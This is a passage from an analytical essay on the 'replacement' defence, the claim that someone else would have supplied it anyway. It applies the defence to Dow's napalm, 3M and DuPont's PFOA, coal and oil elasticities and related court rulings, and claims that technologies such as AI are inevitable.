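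Dow could have set conditions. It did ask whether the military was using napalm indiscriminately, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, assured it that the precautions were as painstaking as they could be without "hamstringing our military operations". The company also relied on doctors who had found few napalm burns in Vietnamese hospitals, but napalm may kill most of its victims before they reach a hospital. In 1969 Doan told protesters that he would try to get Dow out of the contract if they could prove that napalm was falling mainly on civilians.

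Contakes and Jashinsky are fairly sympathetic to Dow, but they criticise it for not pressing the military on its rules of engagement. Those rules treated villagers as legitimate targets if they neither moved to designated settlements nor tried to drive out the guerrillas, so a promise to follow the rules gave them little protection. As the only supplier, Dow was unusually well placed to demand better rules, because replacing it during a war would have taken the Pentagon time and trouble.

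### The shareholders' case

In March 1968 the Medical Committee for Human Rights, a doctors' group that had been given some Dow shares, asked the company to let shareholders vote on selling napalm only to buyers who gave "reasonable assurance" that they would not use it on human beings. After Dow objected that management should choose the company's customers, the committee proposed instead that Dow stop making napalm.

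Dow refused to put either version to a vote. It said that what to make and whom to sell it to were ordinary business decisions for management, and that the committee was mainly promoting a general political or social cause. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American companies' dealings with their shareholders, raised no objection.

The committee went to court, and in *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1970), Judge Edward Tamm sent the case back to the commission for a better explanation. He noted that companies could use Dow's two arguments to exclude almost any proposal as either too specific or too general. He also noted that, by management's own account, Dow had continued to make napalm in spite of business considerations. This weakened management's claim that it was an ordinary business decision, because managers had made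 a moral and political choice with the shareholders' money.

Dow then allowed the vote, and less than 3% of the voting shareholders supported the proposal, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Medical Committee for Human Rights* (1972). The Court set aside Tamm's ruling because the dispute was no longer live. The vote suggests that most shareholders were content to leave the matter to management, though by then Dow had already lost the contract and the vote could not have affected the supply of napalm.

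### Nuremberg

Some critics did not care whether another company would take over. In a 1968 pamphlet, *Dow Shalt Not Kill, or the Civil Liberties of Napalm*, the historian Howard Zinn advocated civil disobedience to obstruct the use of napalm. A campaign with that aim can move on to any company that replaces Dow. Others compared Dow to the German industrialists who had argued at the Nuremberg trials that they were only following orders.

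Wald, one of more than 65 plaintiffs suing Dow over its weapons, made this comparison in detail. Under the law the Allies applied in occupied Germany, a superior's orders did not excuse a crime, although they could reduce the punishment. Wald thought a company had even less excuse than a soldier, because a soldier who disobeys in battle takes a terrible risk, while a company that turns down a contract loses only the profit. He thought some reported uses of napalm in Vietnam might be war crimes, which could make the manufacturer an accessory.

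Doan replied that the American government, unlike Hitler's, was "still representative of and responsive to the will of the people". He said Dow had judged the government's long-range goals for itself and supported them, but would withdraw its support if despots took over. When critics asked whether the company was willing to stand judgment if history proved it wrong, he said yes.

Doan's reply was better than Gerstacker's because he did not pass all the responsibility to the government. He also did not argue that the military would have got its napalm elsewhere, which was the argument that the lawyer for a supplier of Zyklon B had made about the SS. But he answered a question about napalm by talking about a system of government, and even an elected government can bomb villages. Whether Dow was an accessory would depend on what pilots did with the napalm and what the company knew about it.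 Doan's later doubts about the war also weakened the claim that Dow was backing its government's considered judgment.

### 3M, DuPont and PFOA

When a company stops making a chemical, one of its own customers may start making it instead. In May 2000 the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making several fluorine-based chemicals. One of them was PFOS, which it used in its Scotchgard fabric protector. 3M had found PFOS in the blood of people around the world, and the US Environmental Protection Agency was pressing the company to act. The phase-out also covered a related chemical, PFOA, which 3M had sold to DuPont since 1951 for making Teflon.

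DuPont needed PFOA and decided to make its own, opening a plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina, in 2002. It had known since 1984 that PFOA from its West Virginia factory was getting into local drinking water. If anyone at 3M had predicted that another company would make the chemical, they would have been right.

By contrast, no American company replaced 3M as a large-scale producer of PFOS. Chinese manufacturers later expanded their output but made far less than 3M had. 3M's withdrawal therefore had a high replacement rate for one chemical and a much lower one for PFOS. A manager who asked only whether "the business" as a whole would go to a competitor would have missed this difference.

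The effects of 3M's phase-out showed up in the blood tests that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention regularly carries out on a national sample of Americans. Between 1999–2000 and 2003–2004, the average level of PFOS fell by about a third. PFOA fell by about a quarter, even though DuPont was by then making it. The phase-out was probably the main cause of the fall in PFOA, because some of 3M's other products had contained PFOA or broken down into it, and DuPont did not replace those.

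DuPont could not defend its new plant by saying that 3M would otherwise make the PFOA, because 3M had just stopped. DuPont might have found another supplier abroad, but it would still have been creating the demand. An agreement eventually ended its use of PFOA. In 2006 DuPont and seven other companies joined an Environmental Protection Agency programme to cut emissions by 95% by 2010 and work towards eliminating them by 2015.

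## Fossil fuels and the market substitution argument

Coal and oil trade on large markets with published prices, so economists can estimate how much of one producer's output others would replace if it stopped producing. This would have been hard to do for napalm, which had a single buyer. Coal and oil producers nevertheless tend to assert that others would replace all of their output.

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, has gone further, saying that replacing Australian resources with "less clean" ones from other countries would increase global emissions (quoted in Glasswings, *Why the ‘drug dealers defence’ doesn’t work for exporting coal*, 2023). When Gloucester Resources wanted to open the Rocky Hill coal mine in New South Wales, its economist, Brian Fisher, told the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) that if Australian mines did not meet demand, investment would flow to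 mines in countries such as India and Indonesia.

The American example is much larger. After a 2010 environmental study, the Bureau of Land Management, which controls federal land, decided to offer four tracts of Wyoming coal for lease. The tracts would prolong the life of two mines that together produced 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of the country's coal. According to the Tenth Circuit's *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Bureau maintained that refusing the leases was "not likely to affect current or future domestic coal consumption". The Bureau was therefore claiming a replacement rate of 1. Albanese's remark implies that the rate is above 1 when measured in emissions.

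### Deriving the replacement rate

An elasticity measures how strongly a quantity responds to its price. Let e_s be the percentage by which other producers raise their output when the price rises by 1%, and e_d the percentage by which buyers cut their consumption.

Suppose the world uses 10,000 barrels of oil a day and a small producer withdraws 100 of them. At the old price, buyers now want 100 barrels more than sellers are offering, so the price rises until the gap closes. It closes from both sides, because other producers pump more and buyers use less. If the price rises by p per cent, the two responses must add up to the missing barrels:

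(e_s + e_d) × (p/100) × 10,000 = 100.

Other producers account for e_s of this adjustment and buyers for e_d, so the replacement rate is

r = e_s / (e_s + e_d).

If e_s is 0.6 and e_d is 0.4, the price rises by 1%. Other producers add 60 barrels, consumption falls by 40, and r is 0.6.

This version of the formula works only for a producer that is small compared with the market. If a producer supplying a fraction m of the market withdraws completely, the others supply only the remaining 1 − m, and r becomes roughly (1 − m)e_s / ((1 − m)e_s + e_d). With the same elasticities, r falls from 0.60 to about 0.55 when a producer with a fifth of the market withdraws, so the biggest producers are somewhat harder to replace than small ones.

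Replacement is total only if buyers would use exactly the same amount at any price (e_d is zero) or other producers could supply any extra amount without the price rising (e_s is infinite). A cartel that pumped more oil whenever the price began to rise would have the same effect as an infinite e_s, but only while it had spare capacity and stuck to the policy. RenewEconomy, an Australian energy news site, objects less formally that the coal industry's argument treats the relationship between supply and demand as one-way.

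The value of r can rise or fall over time. Within a month, mines cannot expand much and power stations cannot change fuel. Over twenty years, other countries can open new mines, but electricity companies can also build wind farms. Most of the world's banks and insurers now refuse to finance or insure new coal, which makes it less likely that the effect of new mines will prevail. The Conversation concludes that a cut in Australian supply would, in the long run, lead to less substitution and a bigger drop in use than people might think.

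### Estimates for oil and coal

The United Nations Environment Programme reported in 2019 that each barrel of oil left undeveloped in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels over the longer term. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of Sarah Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024) cites this estimate. The estimate comes from studies that take their elasticities from the economics literature, and it implies a replacement rate between 0.4 and 0.8. Leaving a field of 100 million barrels undeveloped would therefore reduce consumption by 20 to 60 million barrels.

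If e_d is 0.4, a replacement rate of 0.4 requires an e_s of about 0.27, while a rate of 0.8 requires 1.6, six times as much. A defender of drilling can reasonably prefer the higher rate, but even then, withholding oil would reduce consumption by a fifth of the amount withheld.

The figures are for oil and do not carry over directly to coal. Electricity companies can replace coal more easily than drivers can replace petrol, which lowers r, but coal is also plentiful, which raises r. A 2008 report by the government's energy forecasters, which the Bureau of Land Management relied on, gives some idea of how demand for coal responds to price. In the report's high-cost scenario, coal in 2030 was 52% more expensive than in the main forecast and Americans used 16% less of it. In the low-cost scenario, it was 29% cheaper and they used 7% more. Dividing the change in use by the change in price gives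 an e_d of about 0.3 in the first scenario and 0.24 in the second.

With an e_d of 0.3, other mines could replace 95% of the lost coal only if their e_s was 5.7, meaning they would raise output by 5.7% for every 1% rise in price. That is conceivable for a fuel as abundant as coal, but the Bureau would have had to show it. American power companies can now switch to cheaper gas and solar power, so demand for coal is probably more responsive to price than it was in 2008.

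Rocky Hill was a better case for the producer, because it would have mined coking coal, which steelmakers use to turn iron ore into iron. About three-quarters of the world's steel came from this process in 2016, and Fisher argued that the alternatives were limited. If he was right, e_d for coking coal is small and r is high. Tim Buckley, an energy analyst who gave evidence for the mine's opponents, replied that new technology and climate policy would reduce demand. He cited an International Energy Agency scenario in which the world has an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C and coking coal use falls by 39% between 2016 and 2040.

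Buckley's evidence is a good reason to doubt that the world needs another mine. It is less relevant to the replacement rate, because demand can shrink without becoming more sensitive to price. In a shrinking market, existing mines may even have spare capacity to replace a competitor's output, although fewer investors will want to pay for a new mine.

### Is the replacement dirtier?

Albanese's argument concerns the equivalence premise. Even if other producers replaced only some of the coal, emissions could still rise if their coal was much dirtier. The buyers who give up coal may also turn to something else that pollutes. To include both effects, let k be the emissions from the replacement fuel and g the average emissions from whatever the other buyers do instead, both relative to the original fuel. The share of the original emissions that happens anyway is then

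r × k + (1 − r) × g.

Suppose r is 0.6. If the buyers who stop using coal switch to solar power or use less electricity, g is zero, and the replacement coal must be at least 67% dirtier to cancel out the benefit of refusing. If they all switch to gas, which produces about half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same electricity, the replacement coal must still be at least 33% dirtier.

Differences between mines are unlikely to produce a gap of that size. Fisher pointed out that Australian mines operate to some of the highest environmental standards in the world, but most of the emissions from coal come from burning it. At Mount Pleasant, a large mine in New South Wales, burning accounts for about 98% of the emissions expected from a planned expansion. If a foreign mine emitted ten times as much during mining and its coal was otherwise identical, the total would be 18% higher. The quality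 of the coal could matter more, since better coal yields more energy per tonne. A government that relies on that difference should say how large it is.

The Bureau of Land Management also predicted that the replacement for Wyoming's coal would do more environmental damage. But it said in the same passage that the replacement would cost more. If so, electricity companies would buy less coal, and not all of Wyoming's coal would be replaced.

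The cleaner-supply argument is stronger for gas. Suppose a country withholds 100 units of gas and other gas producers replace 60. Coal replaces 20 of the remaining 40, and the other 20 are not replaced. Those 20 units of coal produce as much carbon dioxide as 40 units of gas, so total emissions do not fall. If solar power replaced all 40 units instead, emissions would fall by 40%. A gas exporter can therefore have a stronger case when the importing country would otherwise burn coal than when it is building solar farms.

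### Courts that rejected the argument

Judges have usually asked whether someone had enough evidence about substitution, and have seldom estimated a replacement rate themselves. The result has depended a good deal on who had to produce the evidence.

In the Wyoming case, environmental groups argued that the Bureau had not properly compared leasing with not leasing, a comparison American law required. Burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to roughly 6% of the country's emissions in 2008. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the groups. It found that the Bureau had no evidence that other mines could easily replace the coal at a comparable price. It also held that the "perfect substitution assumption" was irrational in itself, because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

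Wyoming's lawyers argued more plausibly that the replacement coal would come from other mines in the same region, with equally low costs. This would have made e_s high, but the Bureau had never made that argument and had described the likely replacements as coming from elsewhere.

The Bureau also argued that any mistake was harmless because it would have issued the leases even if it had found a significant difference in emissions. The judges declined to consider this argument because the Bureau had raised it too late. But by making it, the Bureau showed that it was, in Christensen's terms, an unconditional exporter, whose decision did not depend on its claim about replacement. The court ordered a new analysis but left the leases in place, and miners were already at work on three of the four tracts.

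The judge in the Rocky Hill case refused permission for the mine. He found it was not certain that India or Indonesia would open a mine to replace it, and thought they might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines. Without evidence about prices and other sources of coal, he did not assume that substitution would happen.

The judge answered the claim that mining would move to countries with lower standards by relying on experts for both sides, who agreed that other Australian mines, existing or already approved, could meet the demand. Their evidence rebuts the argument about dirtier foreign coal, but it makes replacement by other Australian coal look more likely. He still concluded that refusing the mine would prevent a meaningful amount of emissions. Both findings can be true only if the other mines would not have expanded enough to make up for Rocky Hill, which he did not show. The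 outcome did not depend on this, because he said the mine's planning, visual and social impacts were reason enough to refuse it.

*Finch* concerned an oil well in Surrey that the county council had approved without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. The UK Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main judgment, dealt with replacement in a few lines at the start, using the United Nations estimate to say that the oil would add to global warming even if one counted only the net increase. The rest of the judgment is about whether the emissions were effects of the project, and he thought they plainly were. The council could still have approved the well once it had assessed those emissions.

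### Courts that accepted it

The argument has been more successful in Queensland. Envlaw, an environmental law website that strongly opposes it, says that the Australian coal industry came to use it routinely after President MacDonald of the state's Land Court adopted it, and that the court's members then seemed to accept it whatever evidence they heard. Fulcher and O'Shaughnessy, writing in 2023, also found that the court had applied it repeatedly until very recently. According to Pursuit's *Climate change in court*, the same reasoning lay behind a 2016 decision by Australia's Federal Court in favour of Adani's Carmichael mine. The judge was not persuaded that the mine, which was to be the largest coal mine in the southern hemisphere, would have any net effect on global emissions.

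The "Living Wonders" case tested the argument again. A volunteer group from Queensland challenged Tanya Plibersek, Albanese's environment minister, over two coal mine extensions, one of them at Mount Pleasant. According to the group's own account, Pearls and Irritations' *Environment Minister resorts to ‘drug dealer’s defence’ for coal mine approvals*, she and the mining companies defended her use of "substitution reasoning" to conclude that neither mine would have a relevant impact. She also argued that each mine's contribution is too small to matter, which Glasswings' *Coal mine climate change case* (2024) calls the "drop in the ocean" argument.

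The Federal Court ruled for Plibersek in 2023, and the full court dismissed the group's appeal the following year. These rulings support the coal industry less than they appear to, because the judges only had to decide whether the minister had reached her decision lawfully. They did not have to decide whether she was right about the coal market, and a minister can lawfully rely on a mistaken forecast.

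The industry's most important success came in the Netherlands. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, including those from the fuel it sold. An appeal court in The Hague overturned the order in 2024. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the judges found that Dutch courts could not impose a specific reduction target on a company for the emissions from the fuel it sells. They also held that an order would be ineffective, because if Shell complied by no longer selling oil and gas, competitors would take its place and emissions would not fall. In the earlier Urgenda case, the same court had rejected the Dutch government's similar argument that companies would move abroad, because the government had not shown that they would.

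The point about competitors makes more economic sense for reselling fuel than for extracting it. If a company stops reselling petrol produced by others, the amount of oil on the market stays the same and another retailer can take over its customers, so the replacement rate is close to 1. If a company leaves oil in the ground, supply falls, the price rises and people use less. Verfassungsblog's *Lessons of a Landmark Lost* notes that the judges left open whether investing in new oil and gas fields might be unlawful. They found that the campaigners had no sufficient interest in an order that would achieve nothing, and did not rule on whether Shell had breached a duty.

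The campaigners also suggested that an order would influence other companies. The Dutch judges thought this too speculative, whereas the Rocky Hill judge was willing to suppose that developing countries might follow Australia. Neither court had much evidence of what others would do. The difference came partly from the burden of proof, because whoever has to prove the replacement rate is likely to lose when nobody knows it. Gloucester Resources had to justify a new mine, while the campaigners had to justify an order against Shell. BIICL's *Procedures and Evidence*, a guide from a British legal research institute, describes market substitution as a historical barrier for people who must prove that a particular project or company caused climate damage.

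### International law and the rulings of 2026

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states directly, but national courts often take account of them. Drugmand (2026), in *Australia’s High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds*, reports that under the opinion, a government could commit an "internationally wrongful act" if it authorises continued fossil fuel activities and so fails to protect the climate. Green (2026), in *Coal in court*, adds that states' duty to prevent significant harm to the climate includes assessing the downstream effects of extraction projects.

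If governments obey a duty of this kind, it weakens the replacement premise, because it also applies to the country that is supposed to supply the replacement. Indonesia would have to assess the effects of its new mine just as Australia would. But if governments ignore the duty, the coal market will work much as before.

The High Court of Australia heard its first climate case in 2026, again about Mount Pleasant. A planning commission had approved an expansion that would double the mine's output, keep it open until 2048 and add about 870 million tonnes of emissions. The commission set aside the emissions from coal burned overseas because the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, attributes them to the countries that burn it. On 7 October the High Court ruled by three to two that the commission had broken the law. According to Climate Case Chart's *Denman Aberdeen Muswellbrook Scone Healthy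 Environment Group v MACH Energy Australia*, the commission should have considered imposing conditions to minimise those emissions.

The judges did not rule on market substitution. The commission had argued that the emissions were another country's responsibility, not that another mine would produce them. Smith (2026), in *A win for the climate or the 'death of mining'*, also stresses that the judges did not find the emissions too high or say the mine must close. It can operate until 2032 under a separate approval, and a lower court will decide what happens to the expansion. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, still called it "total madness" to make a mine accountable for its customers' emissions.

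The ruling does bear on the options premise, since the law required the commission to look beyond approving or refusing the mine as proposed. If refusal would shift all the production to a foreign mine, requiring the Australian company to offset some of its emissions could do more for the climate than refusal, provided the requirement did not make the company's coal too expensive to sell.

The Dutch Supreme Court held a hearing in Shell's case in May 2026. AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports Shell's position that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive. Milieudefensie, the campaign group that sued, replies in *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* that nobody will solve the climate crisis if "everyone keeps pointing the finger at each other". The judges must decide how to assess effectiveness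 and causation when the defendant is a single company, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation*. Chambers' lawyers' guide, *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

### The drug dealer's defence

Australian campaigners were calling the argument the "drug dealer's defence" by 2016, when New Matilda's *Coast And Country Leads Court Challenge To Coal Industry’s ‘Drug Dealers Defence’* (2016) reported on a challenge to the Alpha coal mine in Queensland. The name expresses a moral objection as well as an economic one. A dealer would still be guilty even if he could prove that a rival would have served the same customers, and most people would agree.

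The comparison is unfair to coal in one respect, because coal provides electricity and steel and is legal to sell. A mining company can point to those benefits, but they are a separate defence, like Germany's appeal to the security of Israel, and do not raise the replacement rate.

The Rocky Hill judge gave a legal version of the moral objection. He called it a "logical flaw" to think that an unacceptable impact becomes acceptable because another mine might cause it instead. This rejects the difference premise, but a defender of that premise would not see any flaw in the logic. The judge also described the alternative mine as hypothetical and uncertain, so his reasoning does not settle cases where a replacement is certain.

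On the available estimates, few fossil fuel producers are in that position. The Conversation points out that Plibersek could instead have defended the mines by saying that, in the government's judgment, Australians were unwilling to bear the short-run costs of giving them up. That would have been less comfortable to say in public, but it requires no assumption about mines in Indonesia.

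## Technological inevitability

A coal company that expects other mines to replace its output can name those mines, and economists can estimate how much more they would produce. Nobody can do either for a technology that does not exist yet, so people who call one inevitable have to rely on a general account of how technology develops.

### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a bleak version in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt for its efficiency, including bureaucracy and propaganda as well as machines. He argued that once people let efficiency decide, they are no longer really choosing between methods, and technique becomes autonomous. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist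 Langdon Winner traced this idea through modern political thought. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they already have.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) focused on how machines shape society. He began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Heilbroner thought that inventions come in a fairly fixed order and that machines push societies towards particular kinds of work. But he thought this influence was strongest in the period when capitalism had freed technical change and governments had barely learned to guide it.

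In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three senses of "technological determinism", which StudySmart's *Other thoughts on Technological Determinism* summarises. In the normative sense, technology rules a society that puts efficiency above its ethical and political standards. In the nomological sense, the laws of nature drive technology forward and technology drives social practice, regardless of people's values. The third sense claims only that technology has unintended consequences.

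Only the nomological sense of technological determinism would make a technology's arrival independent of what people want, and Bimber thought only this sense deserved the name. If technology dominates because people value efficiency above everything else, as Ellul feared, they could come to value something else. An invention's unforeseen effects are little reason to think somebody had to build it.

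### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Suppose an engineer is designing software that lets the police recognise faces, and says that the technology is inevitable. She might mean any of four things, each a stronger claim than the one before:

1. Such software will exist at some time.
2. It will exist soon.
3. It will exist soon in this form, which can identify everyone in a crowd.
4. It will exist soon in this form and without safeguards, such as a rule that the police need a judge's permission to use it.

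The near-certainty that such software will exist one day gives her almost no excuse. To satisfy the equivalence premise, she has to claim that without her the police would soon have an equally intrusive system with equally weak safeguards.

She should be much less confident of that. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that someone else will finish the software soon if she refuses, a 70% chance that their version would identify whole crowds, and a 60% chance that such a system would lack safeguards. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%, even if she is certain that the software will exist one day. Some of the other outcomes might be just as bad, but she would have to say which.

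### Simultaneous discovery

The best evidence for inevitability is that people working separately often find the same thing. Ogburn and Thomas's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) lists 148 cases and concludes that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and four observers discovered sunspots in 1611. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives later examples, including the jet engine and the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959.

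In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2009) adds evidence from prehistory, when peoples on different continents had little contact. Hunters in the Amazon and in South-East Asia separately invented the blowgun, with similar poisoned darts and the same odd way of holding the pipe. Kelly also compared the order in which 53 inventions appeared in three regions of the world where they had arisen separately. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order.

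Some of that order was unavoidable, since nobody can make an axe before learning to make a blade. The sample also leaves out inventions that appeared in only one or two of the regions, which would count against inevitability. Kelly himself mentions one, the cart, which the peoples of the Americas never built even though they put wheels on toys.

*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) is often cited in support of inevitability, but Merton, a sociologist, qualified the claim. He agreed that if one of several discoverers had failed, another would have succeeded. However, historians usually know only who solved a problem, not how many others tried, so nobody can say how many competent people must work on it before a solution becomes likely. He wrote that if funders support only one or two of these people, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable",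 at least for a time.

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that individual scientists are replaceable, but much weaker evidence that a society's choices make no difference. Scientists often reach the same result because they have read the same work and been paid to study the same problem. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus's book on population.

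Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for links between multiple discoveries in more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as making the same discovery if later authors cited them in place of the same earlier work, which is a rather loose test. If the discoveries had been independent, very large groups of matching papers would have been extremely rare. They found many more such groups than independence would predict, and concluded that multiple discoveries are not independent. They still agree with Merton that breakthroughs owe more to their historical setting than to individual genius.

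When scientists stop sharing their work, they begin to discover different things. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reports that the First World War cut citations between the two sides by 85%, after which their research topics drifted apart. The research topics of Soviet and American mathematicians also drifted apart during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could help, but Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

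Clancy also tries to estimate how long a discovery would be delayed if one discoverer dropped out. Surveys and publication records suggest that another team beats scientists to a result in about 2–3% of projects. If a discovery has a 3% chance each year of coming from someone else, the chance that nobody else makes it in 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. Important ideas attract more competitors, so Clancy also tries a rate of 10% a year, which lowers this to 12%.

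If an important discovery has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it will very likely arrive eventually, but the chance that it arrives within five years is only 41%, and the average wait is ten years. These rates are rough and might rise as a field advances. Kelly accepts an estimate that relativity would have taken at least ten more years without Albert Einstein, and treats this as a small exception to the rule, but ten years would be a long delay for a dangerous technology.

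Kelly concedes that the form of an invention is not inevitable. At least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, but nothing required him to use carbonised bamboo for the filament. The use of an invention can vary even more. In 1948, within months of Bell Labs, two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor, but Westinghouse saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory.

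### Technologies that people delayed or refused

Even useful inventions that nobody opposes can arrive late. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on the maser, the forerunner of the laser. The maser's scientific and technical ingredients were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

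People have also held back technologies on purpose. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists cases where concern about safety or ethics seems to have drastically slowed something valuable. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas gives a longer list, including nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states have begun or considered.

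Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases but says many need much more analysis. Some of his explanations are doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries' short range must have mattered too. But he may also have missed many cases, because a technology that nobody built leaves few records.

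Human cloning and embryo editing are harder to dismiss as failures of engineering. Scientists had cloned a sheep by 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

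He Jiankui's experiment confirmed the prediction that somebody would edit babies. But it produced only a handful of children and no industry followed, so the replacement rate was tiny, and a fertility clinic could not have used the prediction to defend offering the service itself. Grace finds the case notable because countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and she knows of no explicit agreement between them. The temptation may be smaller than she suggests. Parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can often have their embryos screened instead, and a government hoping for more capable citizens would have to wait twenty years for the first adults.

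Nuclear power is a better test, because it already worked and could make money. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that resisting nuclear power costs some countries billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and causes thousands or tens of thousands of deaths.

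The United States did not ban nuclear power, but its safety rules have made plants ten times as expensive to build, according to Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut costs by a constant fraction. Then regulation and public opposition pushed costs up, and because companies built fewer plants, they learned less about building them cheaply. Restraint here made the technology less attractive and further restraint easier, whereas the American embargo on Turkey helped to create a new arms industry.

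Some replacement occurred, since Italy imports electricity from France, much of it nuclear. But French reactors have not made up for all the plants that other countries chose not to build. This does not show that the refusals were wise, and Korzekwa thinks the public is gravely mistaken to support America's current safety rules.

### Were the temptations too weak?

A believer in inevitability can reply that people give up only the technologies they don't much want. The technologies Korzekwa discusses were worth hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars to society, but it is unclear how much of that any one company or government could have kept. He calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. For example, deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many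 thousands of lives, but Pfizer and Moderna would not necessarily have earned much more.

Geoengineering is a partial counterexample to technological inevitability. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, and AI Impacts estimates that a large country doing it alone would gain about $10 billion a year after costs. No large country had tried it by March 2023. Researchers had attempted two small outdoor experiments since 2010, but other scientists and environmental groups had prevented both. However, $10 billion a year is not a huge sum for a large country, and the taboo on research was fragile. Scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject until 2006, when the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year.

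The reply also becomes circular if the only evidence that a temptation was weak is that people resisted it. Maas warns that when a state gives up a technology, observers tend to assume that the technology was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Avoiding this mistake would require estimating what the technology was worth before looking at what happened to it.

Rules and ethical norms against a practice can make it less tempting. Korzekwa imagines Pfizer infecting volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, and thinks the disgrace might have destroyed the company. So if Pfizer had little to gain from doing this, that was partly because of those rules and norms.

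Still, the reply is right that these cases are a poor guide to technologies that pay quickly. A reader commenting on Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that the gains from AI are much easier to realise than those from nuclear power, because a company can train and release a system within a year. Maas similarly concedes that states and companies have found it easier to abandon projects that needed years of work, had an uncertain payoff and gave them nothing profitable to sell along the way, and he doubts that AI is like this.

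### A prediction that makes itself true

Belief in inevitability can also bring a technology about. Grace illustrates this with a simple game between two sides that are deciding whether to build a dangerous machine. Each has ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other side has. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything. One side's expected gains and losses are:

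| | The other side builds | The other side refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Refrain** | −10 | 0 |

Each side does best by copying the other. If q is the probability that the other side will build, building has an expected value of −1 − 5q and refraining has an expected value of −10q, so building is better whenever q is more than 0.2. If each side thinks there is a 25% chance that the other will build, both build, and each has an expected loss of six units. Each side's fear of the other then proves correct, although both would have refrained if they had trusted each other a little more.

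Grace made up these numbers, and the result depends on them. If the chance of disaster is below 45%, each side gains by building, regardless of what the other does. If it is above 90%, each side should refrain regardless. A prediction about what the other side will do can decide the outcome only if the chance is between those limits.

Something similar happens outside games. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of technology when competition between states is more intense, because they fear attack or coercion. Kelly says that every inventor he has known was rushing to publish or patent an idea before somebody else did. He takes this as a sign that inventors privately believe in inevitability. But the rush also makes inventions arrive sooner, so it partly causes what he is trying to explain.

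Belief in inevitability can also lead people to join work they would otherwise have avoided. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago accuses the AI company Mechanize of reasoning that people who cannot stop full automation might as well help to build it. Each person who accepts this argument adds to the workforce, which makes the next person more replaceable.

The first developer of a technology may do more than anyone else to make it true that someone else will build it. Heninger points out that inventing something usually takes capital, educated workers and a culture that encourages innovation, whereas copying it is much easier once the designs exist and the benefits are clear. When a pioneer says that others would soon have done the same, those others may be rivals who could have done it only by copying the pioneer.

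### The value of a delay

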